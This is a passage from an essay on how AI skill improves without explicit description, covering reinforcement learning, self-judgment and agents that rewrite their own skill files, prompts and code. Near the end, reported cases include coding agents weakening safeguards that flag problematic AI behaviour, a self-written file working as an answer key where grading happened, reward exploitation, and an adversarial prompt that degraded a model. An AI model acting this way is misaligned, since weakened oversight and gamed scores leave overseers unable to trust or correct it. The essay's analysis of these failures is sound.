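| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

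Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and it is too small to support much more. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games. The teaching may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, although players this strong already do so routinely. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier, since the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random.

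If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without a verbal description. The method does not produce one, and the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. They described the concept behind the bishop's detour as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but doubted that this captured it fully. The list of weights is exact but would mean nothing to a chess player. The researchers could still use it for teaching, by picking out positions that illustrated the same idea.

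### Describable by someone else

These studies do not settle premise 1, that much expert competence does not take the form of rules. The shape of the bead helps to identify male chicks whether or not Carlson's brain contained a rule about it, and the clone's rules worked even though the pilots used different cues. The weaker claim, that much expert competence goes unstated, still holds. But when experts cannot describe a skill, someone else may be able to describe part of it, especially with many examples and a way to check the description. An expert's failure to explain a skill is therefore not enough evidence for the supply reading.

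In the garage, the mechanic could tell a worn starter motor from a loose cable by the sound but could not say how. Suppose a colleague records the sounds of fifty cars with known faults and notices that most with loose cables click rapidly, while most with worn starters make a single clunk. The colleague could then add a rule to the program: IF the engine does not turn AND it clicks rapidly, THEN advise tightening the cable. The program would have to ask drivers about clicks, which none of its existing rules mention. The mechanic might still do better with unusual cars, as professional sexers do with rare chicks.

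Once the program has a term for clicks and enough recorded cases, it could use a method like C4.5 to work out such a rule without the colleague's help.

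## How a skill can improve without being described

C4.5 and the mechanic's colleague would both improve the garage program by giving it a description it lacked. But Samuel's program improved its weights without a new description, and people learned to run the sugar factory without getting better at answering questions about it. Something other than a description of the skill must have produced these improvements.

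### What takes the place of a description

A skill can improve without being described if behaviour varies, a signal ranks the outcomes, and a process makes the more successful behaviour more likely in future. Natural selection is the clearest example. Suppose 1 bird in 100 inherits a slightly thicker beak, and birds with thicker beaks leave 11 surviving offspring for every 10 that other birds leave. The ratio of thick beaks to ordinary ones then grows by a tenth each generation. After 50 generations about 54% of the birds have the thicker beak, and after 100 about 99% do, although nothing in the birds represents what the beak is for.

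If all the beaks were alike, there would be nothing to select. If thickness made no difference to the number of offspring, the share of thick beaks would change only by chance. And if chicks did not inherit their parents' beak thickness, the effects of selection in one generation would not carry over to the next.

The garage program that scores its rules produces little variation, because it tries a different rule only after the top-scoring rule has lost enough points. A program can avoid this by choosing rules partly at random.

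### A rule that adjusts one number

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of learning rules for neural networks that choose at random. He called them REINFORCE. After each trial, every adjustable number θ in the network changes by

Δθ = α(*r* − *b*) × ∂ln *g*/∂θ.

Here *r* is the reward, *b* is a baseline to compare it with, α sets the step size, and *g* is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The last factor measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the logarithm of *g*. When the reward is above the baseline, the update moves θ in the direction that makes the same action more likely.

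Take a learner with one adjustable number and two possible moves, A and B. It picks A with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−θ).

For this formula, the last factor in the rule is 1 − *p* when the learner picks A and −*p* when it picks B. Suppose the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the step size is 1 and the baseline is 0. θ starts at 0, so the learner initially picks A half the time.

If the program picks A, θ rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the probability of A becomes 0.62. If it picks A again, θ rises by another 0.38 to about 0.88, and the probability becomes 0.71. Picking B leaves θ unchanged because the reward is 0.

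On the first trial, θ rises by 0.5 half the time and stays the same otherwise, so the average change is 0.25. This is also the slope at which the learner's expected reward rises with θ at this point. Williams proved that, in general, the average change equals the step size times the slope, provided that one step size is used throughout. The rule achieves this without estimating the slope or storing the information needed to estimate it. Williams thought "non-model-based" might be a more informative name for such rules than "simple".

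The rule updates θ without representing what θ is for. The arithmetic would be the same whether A and B were chess moves or car repairs. The rule depends on what θ does only through its last factor, which comes from the formula that links θ to the learner's choices. Whoever derived that factor had to know the formula, but nobody had to know why A earns more than B, which is the part of the skill that an expert might be unable to explain.

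Reward alone can mislead such a learner. Suppose A now earns 2 and B earns 1. If the learner picks B first, θ falls to −0.5 and the probability of A falls to 0.38, although A is the better move. Picking B again lowers that probability to 0.29. The average change still favours A, but an unlucky run of B choices can leave the learner choosing B permanently.

A baseline between the two rewards removes this danger. With *b* = 1.5, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the learner picks A on the first trial and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 if it picks B, so A becomes more likely either way. The learner can use a running average of its past rewards as the baseline, so the baseline doesn't require any knowledge of the moves either.

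### TD-Gammon

The backgammon program TD-Gammon showed how far such learning could go in a difficult game. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that its neural network estimated the chances of each result from a given position. For each roll of the dice, the program scored every legal move and played the best one, for both sides. It then adjusted the network's weights, *w*, by temporal difference learning, which treats the change from one estimate to the next as the error:

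*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α(*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ,

where the sum runs over all the positions so far, from *k* = 1 to *t*. *Y*ₜ is the network's estimate at step *t*, and ∇*Y*ₖ shows how each weight affected the estimate at step *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction reaches earlier estimates. If λ is 0.5, the latest estimate gets the full correction, the one before it gets half, and the one before that a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

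In the first experiments, the network received only the number of pieces at each point on the board. Its weights were random at first, so it played at random, and games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it learned to hit the opponent's exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 internal units played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features he had designed by hand.

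The 40 internal units in Tesauro's network matter because Samuel's program could not invent new terms. The weights leading into these units formed patterns that roughly matched features a human designer might have chosen, although nobody had supplied a list of them. People had still designed the architecture, and the network could represent only features that this architecture could compute from the board.

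Tesauro added human knowledge to later versions in the form of Neurogammon's hand-made features, and the program then became much stronger. In 1991 the first of these versions lost by 13 points over 51 games against three top players. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by moving a single piece to a point where the opponent could easily hit it. The program's analysis favoured a less risky move with one of the back pieces. Some players tried it with notable success in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from competition. The program could not explain the new move, but players could still copy it and test it.

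The learning appears to have depended partly on the dice. The network always played the move it rated highest, so the variation in its games came largely from the rolls. Tesauro warns that in a game without dice, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself. Researchers had found such failures in checkers and Go.

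The other is that the signal had to rank moves correctly but did not have to value them accurately. TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while good moves often differ by much less. But the positions it compared were similar, so the errors were too. Suppose two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.25 points, and the network rates them 0.42 and 0.37. Both ratings are too high by 0.12, so the program still picks the better move.

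*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* describes an even cruder method that also worked. Pollack and Blair started with a network of about 4,000 weights, all set to zero. They played it against slightly altered copies of itself and changed its weights when a copy did better. This produced a competitive player without temporal difference learning or any calculation of how each weight affected the result. TD-Gammon's success may therefore have come more from self-play and the nature of backgammon than from its learning rule.

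### Must a good regulator contain a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a well-known theorem that seems to show that such learners must describe something after all. If the title is true, and skilled action is a kind of regulation, a skill would seem to require a representation of whatever the skilled person or program deals with.

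The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine the outcome. Suppose cold and mild days are equally common, and a heater has two settings:

| Heater | Cold day | Mild day |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20° | 30° |
| Low | 10° | 20° |

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes are more predictable. If the regulator picks a setting at random, the room is at 20° half the time, at 10° a quarter of the time, and at 30° a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it picks "high" on cold days and "low" on mild ones, the room is always at 20° and the entropy is zero.

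The theorem says that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always gives the same response to the same state. In mathematical terms, there is a function *h* from states of the system to responses of the regulator. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
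2. Shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so all the responses it gives to any one state must lead to the same outcome.
3. The regulator can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest, with no loss. What remains is a function from states to responses.

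In the theorem, "model" means only this function. The heater's regulator could be two wires from a thermometer, with no structure that stands for the weather and no part that reads such a structure, so its information would be tacit by Dennett's test.

The function can even be constant. Suppose the room also has an insulated shutter that keeps it at 20° in any weather. A regulator that always closes the shutter is as successful as possible, and it fits the theorem because it responds the same way to every state. It would count as a model of the weather without containing any information about it.

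Conant and Ashby allow that a designer may build the model explicitly or that it may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". They also point out that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, if it is needlessly complicated. They go further than their theorem when they conclude that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem describes a regulator that is already as good as it can be, and does not cover how it got that way or regulators that are merely quite good.

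A defender of the objection could say that hard tasks need more than a fixed response to each state, since a chess program, for example, has to evaluate positions it has never encountered. Learning can produce internal structures that represent things, and researchers found numbers inside AlphaZero's network that tracked many human chess concepts. But AlphaZero did not need those concepts to start learning, and the researchers had to search for them afterwards.

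The theorem is also about a model of the *system*, such as the weather and the room, while the argument about reflective programs is about a representation of the program's own skill. A heating program could have a detailed, explicit model of the weather and no description of how it chooses a setting.

### Judging better than producing

The rules of backgammon determine who has won, but many other tasks have no such test of success, and a system may have to evaluate its own work. It can still improve if it is better at evaluating answers than at producing them. For example, it is easier to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to find those two factors.

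Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formal definition of this difference for language models, which generate text and can also grade it. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers from a model *f*. A judge *g* scores these answers, and a weighting rule keeps the ones with high scores, or gives them more weight. If *f*′ stands for the resulting selection of answers, the generation–verification gap is

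gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*).

For self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. It then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Of the 50 it keeps, 64% are right, compared with 40% of the original 100, a gap of 24 percentage points. Training the model on those 50 answers should raise its accuracy from 40% towards 64%. If it had accepted half the right answers and half the wrong ones, the proportion would have stayed at 40% and the gap would have been zero.

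Song and colleagues list three conditions for a model to improve this way: its answers must differ in quality, the judge must be informative about that quality, and training must reproduce the improvement from selection. These are measurable versions of variation, ranking and a way to make success more likely. If the trained model's answers fall short of the selected answers by at most ε in quality, the model improves by at least the gain from selection minus ε.

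The judge does not need to state its standards. A listener may hear that a note is wrong without being able to sing the right one or say what is wrong with it. In some of the experiments by Song and colleagues, the model wrote out reasons for its scores, which worked more reliably than simply choosing between "correct" and "incorrect". But those reasons were about a particular answer to a mathematical problem, not about how the model produces answers.

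Their results, from models released by 2024, also show where self-judgment fails. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every method of judging, although they got some answers right. With certain methods, the gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, once the researchers adjusted for the model's room to improve. The gap was also larger when a stronger model judged a weaker one.

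Most models did not improve themselves on tasks that depended on retrieving information, as the supply reading would lead us to expect. A model that has never encountered a fact may produce it by chance, but it has no good way to recognize it as true. Self-judgment can make better use of what a model already contains, as chunking did for Soar, but it adds nothing from outside.

The improvement also stopped after a few rounds of judging and retraining, when the gap fell to zero. This happened about as fast in large models as in small ones. The answers became less varied too. The one-number learner shows why success can reduce variation. Once it picks A 99% of the time, it tries B only once in a hundred trials, so it would take a long time to discover that B had become the better move.

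Some judges choose among answers instead of grading them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive gap as a case where a method of choosing among several answers, such as taking the most common one, is right more often than a single answer. The paper found evidence of a gap on three of its test datasets, so a model could use agreement with its own most common answer as a training signal.

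Majority voting works when a model's mistakes are spread over many different answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. With enough attempts, the most common answer will almost certainly be right. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will usually win the vote, and training the model on it will make the mistake even more common.

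### Improving the training instead of the skill

By changing how they practise, people often improve a skill they cannot describe. A cyclist who does not know how she balances can still decide to ride more slowly, or on gravel, and see whether she gets steadier.

A program can take the same indirect route if it represents its training procedure. For example, someone who adds a baseline to Williams's rule in the two-move learner needs to know about rewards and step sizes, but not about moves A and B. Tesauro likewise improved TD-Gammon's play without specifying how to play backgammon, by giving it a larger network and more games. He also suggested starting with a high value of λ and lowering it during training.

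The narrower version of premise 2 still holds here, since a program that rewrites its training code by reasoning changes only that code, which it represents. But the change then affects weights that the program has not represented and perhaps could not interpret. So even the narrower conclusion of the argument about reflective programs needs the word "directly". By reasoning, a program can *directly* improve only the part of its competence that it represents, though it may improve the rest by reasoning about how it learns.

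Lenat's experience with EURISKO suggests that it is not easy for a program to improve its own code. EURISKO could read its control code but still introduced bugs whenever it changed that code. Training code has the advantage that a program can test a change by training a small model with the old code and the new code and comparing the results.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports such tests on a large scale. The company had 18 AI models work without human help on a contest based on nanoGPT, a small program for training a language model. The models tried to improve the optimizer, the part of the training code that decides how to adjust the network's weights. Lower scores are better, and the models had to bring the score down from a baseline of 3,290 towards the human record of 2,600. In results from about August 2026, the best models had closed much of the distance:

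| Model | Best score | Share of the distance closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

The runs lasted very different lengths of time, so the final scores are not a fair ranking. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had reached 3,010, or about 41% of the way, and was still ahead of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 but closed less than half as much of the distance, which suggests that results also depend on which experiments a model chooses. A model that knows a lot about optimizers can use that knowledge to choose changes to the code rather than vary it blindly.

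This is direct evidence that AI agents can improve a training procedure, though none had beaten the human record. It is only indirect evidence of self-improvement, because the agents were training a small, separate model. To improve themselves, or at least their successors, they would need to find changes that also work in the far larger runs that produce such agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that the share its agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents,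 so the rise does not measure ability alone.

The agents' success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI put their success rate at 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures come from different tasks, so they may not be another case of judging being easier than producing, and they don't show whether an agent that notices a fault in a training run can also fix it. Neither figure measures how often agents improve training code, so the nanoGPT contest is better evidence on that point.

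### Weak signals, rare rewards and side effects

A learner of this kind gets better at whatever its signal rewards. Suppose the garage rewards its program for the price of each repair a driver accepts. The program will learn to recommend starter motors to drivers with flat batteries, using the same REINFORCE arithmetic it would use to learn good advice. EURISKO's heuristic H59 also exploited a weak signal, by crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

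A learner can get stuck even when its reward signal is accurate. Williams found that some of the more obvious ways to reward a network had severe false maxima, where every small change makes the results worse although a much better arrangement exists further away. He often had to choose the reward carefully before his networks could find a solution, so the reward included some human knowledge of the task.

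Rare rewards cause a different problem. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with two options, and the learner gets a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly at all 20. If it guesses, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Every failure gets a reward of 0, so with a baseline of 0 the rule changes nothing until the first success, which would take nearly three years on average at a thousand attempts a day. TD-Gammon avoided this problem because even random games of backgammon eventually end with a winner.

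When a reward arrives, the learner still has to work out which of its actions led to it. The version of REINFORCE for tasks with many steps gives every action the same credit, and Williams reports that it was especially slow. Even a partial description can help a great deal. If somebody tells the learner the first 10 of the 20 steps, its chance of guessing the rest rises to about 1 in 1,000, and it could expect its first reward within a day or so. A learner can therefore improve without a description, but having one can reduce the practice it needs from an impossible amount to a practical one.

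A learner that improves without a description also has no record of what else has changed. Suppose the number θ that controls the choice between A and B also controls a choice between C and D that never comes up in training. After two rewards for A, the probability of C has also risen from 0.50 to 0.71. No reward depended on C, so neither the learner nor anyone who looks only at its rewards will detect the change. In a large neural network, each of the many weights can affect many kinds of behaviour.

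The fall in variety that Song and colleagues observed is a side effect of this sort. They found it only because they measured variety separately from accuracy. They also warn that if a test requires answers in a certain format, a model may score better after training just because it has learned the format, while its underlying answers stay the same.

The indirect route has the same weakness on a larger scale, because one change to the training code can affect everything the trained model does. An optimizer wins the nanoGPT contest by reaching a set standard quickly, and any other effects on the model would need separate tests. Agents with access to the code around them can also change more than their task requires. EconoTimes reports, citing an OpenAI incident report from October 2026, that two of the company's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

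An advantage of written rules is that people can read which words changed when an agent rewrites its own instructions, though they still have to test what the new words do.

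## Language-model agents: written skills and knowledge of their own methods

An agent that rewrites its own instructions consists of a language model and software that passes the model's output to tools, such as a code editor or a search engine, and returns the results. Most of the agent's competence lies in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. The model computes with these numbers but does not read them. It can read, and often edit, its instructions, the code of its tools and any notes it keeps, because these are text.

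This allows a more direct test of the argument about tacit skill than the programs of the 1980s did. Researchers can freeze the weights and let an agent rewrite its text, or keep the text fixed and train the weights, and compare the results on the same tasks.

An agent also reverses the division of labour in the garage program, where the rules held nearly all the knowledge and the interpreter could only match symbols. The agent's interpreter is the model, which already contains a great deal of knowledge. If a mechanic gave it the sentence "try cheap repairs first", it would not need a price list to infer that charging a battery costs less than a new starter motor. Maes thought it an open question how far anyone could build a system that complied with such statements. Language models comply with many of them, though not reliably, using a competence that nobody has written down.

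Some companies publish their models' weights, so an agent could in principle open the file that contains its own. It might learn from the file that a certain weight is 0.0173, but not how that weight affects the agent's behavior.

### Skill files

Many agents now use skill files, which are short documents, sometimes with scripts attached, that explain how to do a kind of task. The agent at first sees only the file's name and a brief description, and opens the rest if it judges the file useful.

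*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these files with the knowledge in a model's weights, which it calls static and opaque. People can inspect, revise and share a skill file. The survey also calls skill files an agent's "muscle memory", but the term fits the weights better, since muscle memory is a skill people have without a written procedure.

Experts write many of these files, much as they once supplied rules for MYCIN. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million files in public collections, and the average file scored 6.2 out of 12 on their own quality scale. To test whether good files help, they gave agents practical tasks, such as using river-flow records to find places at risk of flooding, and a fixed program checked each result. The agents were tested with no skill file, with files that people had written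 for that kind of problem, and with files that the agents had to write for themselves.

The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 7,308 runs with seven combinations of model and agent software. Files written by people raised the pass rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Files that the agents wrote for themselves were tested with five of the combinations and lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points.

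In a later version with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, files written by people gave almost the same gain, 16.6 points. Self-written files, tested with three combinations, did worse than before. This time one session wrote the files without solving the task, and a fresh session tried to solve it with only those files to help.

| Agent software and model | No file | Self-written file | File written by people |
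|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues looked at some of the runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the file. In some Claude Code runs, writing the file used up time that the task needed. Other files contained mistakes stated as fact. One included an instruction to treat the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent followed it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The checking program at the time rejected that reading of the data, though a later version accepts it.) In the clearest success, the agent had written its file in the same workspace where its work would be graded, and the file was more an answer key than a reusable skill.

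The files that people wrote sometimes raised pass rates greatly. On the flood task, agents passed 1.9% of the time without a file and 68.5% of the time with one that named the statistical distribution American government hydrologists normally use. It is hard to say whether this favours the supply reading or the access reading. The distribution appears in many textbooks, so the models had probably encountered it in training but failed to use it, which fits the access reading. But gains were largest in natural science and smallest in mathematics, and Li and colleagues suggest that files help most where training covered the procedures poorly, which fits the supply reading.

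### Writing a file and testing it

*SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in SkillsBench wrote their files after seeing the task and used them immediately. They had no results to learn from, so a file could contain only what the model already knew or guessed, and writing it down was unlikely to improve performance.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, June 2026) seems at first to contradict SkillsBench. The study tested 13 models with two versions of 22 skill files for office and software work, one based on people's published files and the other drafted by a language model. In the four professional roles where files mattered most, the model-drafted version scored higher in 37 of 52 comparisons, and the two versions tied in 2.

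Several differences help explain this. The researchers put the file directly into the model's instructions, so the model always read it. Each model had to answer in a single reply without tools, and it did not have to write the file as part of the task. All 13 models received the same generated files, so nearly all of them used a file written by another model. Each file also covered a broad kind of work, such as handling spreadsheets, rather than a single task.

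The handcrafted files were also not a strong baseline. GPT-5.4 Mini completed 43% of the data science tasks with no file and 33% with the handcrafted ones. With the better version for each model, the average gain over having no file was only 2.8 points.

When another agent read the records of what had gone wrong and revised the handcrafted files once, scores rose by a further 3.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. But revision could also fit a file too closely to the cases used to revise it. One method raised scores on its practice tasks by 14.9 points but lowered them on new tasks by 2.7. A file about PDF documents that had improved on project managers' tasks worsened performance on data scientists' tasks, and vice versa. Project managers mostly wanted summaries, while data scientists wanted to extract data.

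In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (August 2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues examined what kind of experience a skill file should be based on. They collected successful and failed attempts at each task, had a model condense five of them into a file, and gave agents the file for the same task. On one set of command-line tasks, Codex succeeded 59% of the time without a file, 75% with files based on five successes, and 52% with files based on five failures.

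The same experience could also help or harm, depending on whether the model that wrote the file had been shown which attempts worked. When the file drew on three successes and two failures, Gemini succeeded 75% of the time if the writing model had seen the results and 40% if it had not, compared with 50% without any file.

Jiang and colleagues also had a language model judge how each file affected the agent. In 65.7% of cases, the file gave the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. In just 4.5%, it supplied knowledge the agent had lacked. The files reduced failures in setting up the software from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but reduced errors in the logic of a solution only from 8.3% to 7.4%.

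This suggests that agents often have the competence for each step but do not use it consistently, which is closer to the access reading. However, these files came from agents' own attempts, so they were unlikely to contain much that agents did not know. The 4.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about files from human experts.

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, October 2026), a study of financial tasks, tested written advice separately from the working programs that often come with it. Documents written by people raised scores by 5.6 points on their own, and programs written by people raised them by 19.5. The two together raised scores by 16.2 points, less than the programs alone, partly because agents had a limited number of turns and spent some of them reading. Documents helped most on a task that required identifying kinds of risk, partly because the document listed the exact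 labels that the scoring program accepted.

Files that agents wrote for themselves added 0.5 points in the main experiment, which could have been chance. However, the software had been cutting long documents short. In a smaller follow-up without this restriction, self-written files added 3.9 points. Agents still scored 6.6 points higher with comparable documents written by people than with their own. Bek and colleagues note that self-written files might do better if agents could keep, test and correct them over time, which the study did not try.

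Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published the same month, did try it. An agent started with a skill file that named the task but contained no advice, and improved it in a loop:

1. It tried the practice version of the task with the current file and read the record of what happened.
2. It worked out why the attempt had failed and wrote one or two revised files.
3. It tested each revision on the task.
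4. A separate session of the model reviewed the revisions, without seeing the agent's reasoning, and rejected any that made no real change or that no agent had opened.
5. The agent chose a file to continue from, or stopped.

GPT-6 Luna both wrote the files and used them, and its weights did not change. It could try up to four revisions of each file. Its pass rate on 83 SkillsBench tasks was 45.5% with no file, 42.9% with files it had written but not tested, 56.4% with files written by people, and 60.7% with files it had tested and revised.

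The studies used different tasks and models, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but testing stands out as the main difference.

| Self-written files | Tested and revised? | Change from no file |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, later version | No | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
| Bek and colleagues, main experiment | No | +0.5 |
| Bek and colleagues, follow-up | No | +3.9 |
| Tao and colleagues, untested files | No | −2.6 |
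| Tao and colleagues, revised files | Yes | +15.2 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the model, software and tasks were the same. But the testing used about 8.7 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) for each revised file, and it required a program that could score the attempts.

Revision by trial and error found some procedures that people's files lacked, but missed others that they contained. In mathematics, agents passed 92% of the time with the revised files and 40% with people's, although there were only five such tasks. People's files did better in finance (37.8% against 26.7%) and cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%). On tasks that agents never passed without a file but often passed with a person's, revised files brought the pass rate to 29.2%. On another 19 tasks, which agents never passed with a person's file or with none, the pass rate with revised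 files was 30.5%.

The agent's method of revising files was itself written in a skill file, and the agent improved it with the same loop. With the original method, the pass rate was 55.9%, nearly five points below the final result. Tao and colleagues credit the gain mainly to a stricter standard of evidence that the agent had written into the file. It now accepted a correction only if a new attempt made progress on the failure in question, and not merely because the revised file mentioned the problem. This is an explicit principle about how to improve, like those EURISKO's heuristics sometimes produced about themselves. The researchers kept the scoring out of the agent's reach, as Lenat eventually had to do with EURISKO.

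### Rewriting instructions or training the weights

If an agent can practise a task many times, is it better to change its instructions or its weights? Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared the two. GEPA is a method for improving a prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with each task. It keeps a pool of prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool and try it on a few examples.
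2. Show a language model the prompt, the record of each attempt, the scores, and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message.
3. Have that model work out what went wrong and write a new prompt.
4. Try the new prompt on the same examples and add it to the pool if it scores better.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that are the best so far on at least one example, which preserves variety. In a test on four kinds of task, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, whereas always revising the leading prompt raised it by 6.1.

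One of the prompts was for a system that answers questions by searching twice. It began as a single line instructing the model to produce a search query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded this into a page of advice, which included using the second search to look for what the first had missed. The example given was a question about the population of a region, for which the first search had found only one small parish. The model extracted this strategy, which nobody had written down, from its own failed searches.

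The alternative was GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. It adjusts the weights and leaves the prompt unchanged. Both methods started from the same small model, Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Before | GRPO (weights) | GEPA (prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following detailed instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
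| Checking claims against sources | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO made 24,000 attempts at each task, while GEPA made between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA probably needed fewer because it got more information from each attempt. GRPO received only a score, which does not show which step went wrong. GEPA's model could read that the second search had repeated the first and write an instruction against it. It could do this only because it could already interpret searches, questions and error messages. A learner that started from random weights, as TD-Gammon did, could not have used this method.

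The exception in the table is competition mathematics, where training the weights helped more. This may be because a few sentences can correct a poor search strategy, but no short instruction makes a model much better at solving hard problems.

These figures come from one small model and one set of training choices, so they do not show that changing prompts is generally better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends distinguishing how quickly a method finds good behaviour from how much behaviour it could ever produce. GEPA's advantage with few attempts is evidence about speed. The paper also cites a 2026 comparison in which GRPO outperformed a simpler kind of prompt search on some tasks, and another in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes. The two approaches can be combined. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), the model practises with several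 of GEPA's prompts while reinforcement learning adjusts its weights.

Written instructions have the advantage that another model can use them. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model, by 9 points. GRPO's adjustments to Qwen's weights could not be used in a network with a different structure.

People can read these prompts but cannot always predict their effects. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to look for prompts that made a model worse while still stating the task correctly. One resulting prompt added a few harmless facts, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, and the model ended most of its replies with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an actual answer.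 A reader and the model could both see every word of the prompt, but its effect depended on weights that neither could interpret. An agent that edits its own prompt likewise has to run the new version to find out what the edit does.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

EURISKO could edit its control code but introduced bugs whenever it did. An agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of change successfully. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Almost no practical system can produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

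It began with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model's weights never changed, but the agent could rewrite all of the software around them. The procedure had four steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely choices, as are agents that have had few descendants.
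2. The chosen agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

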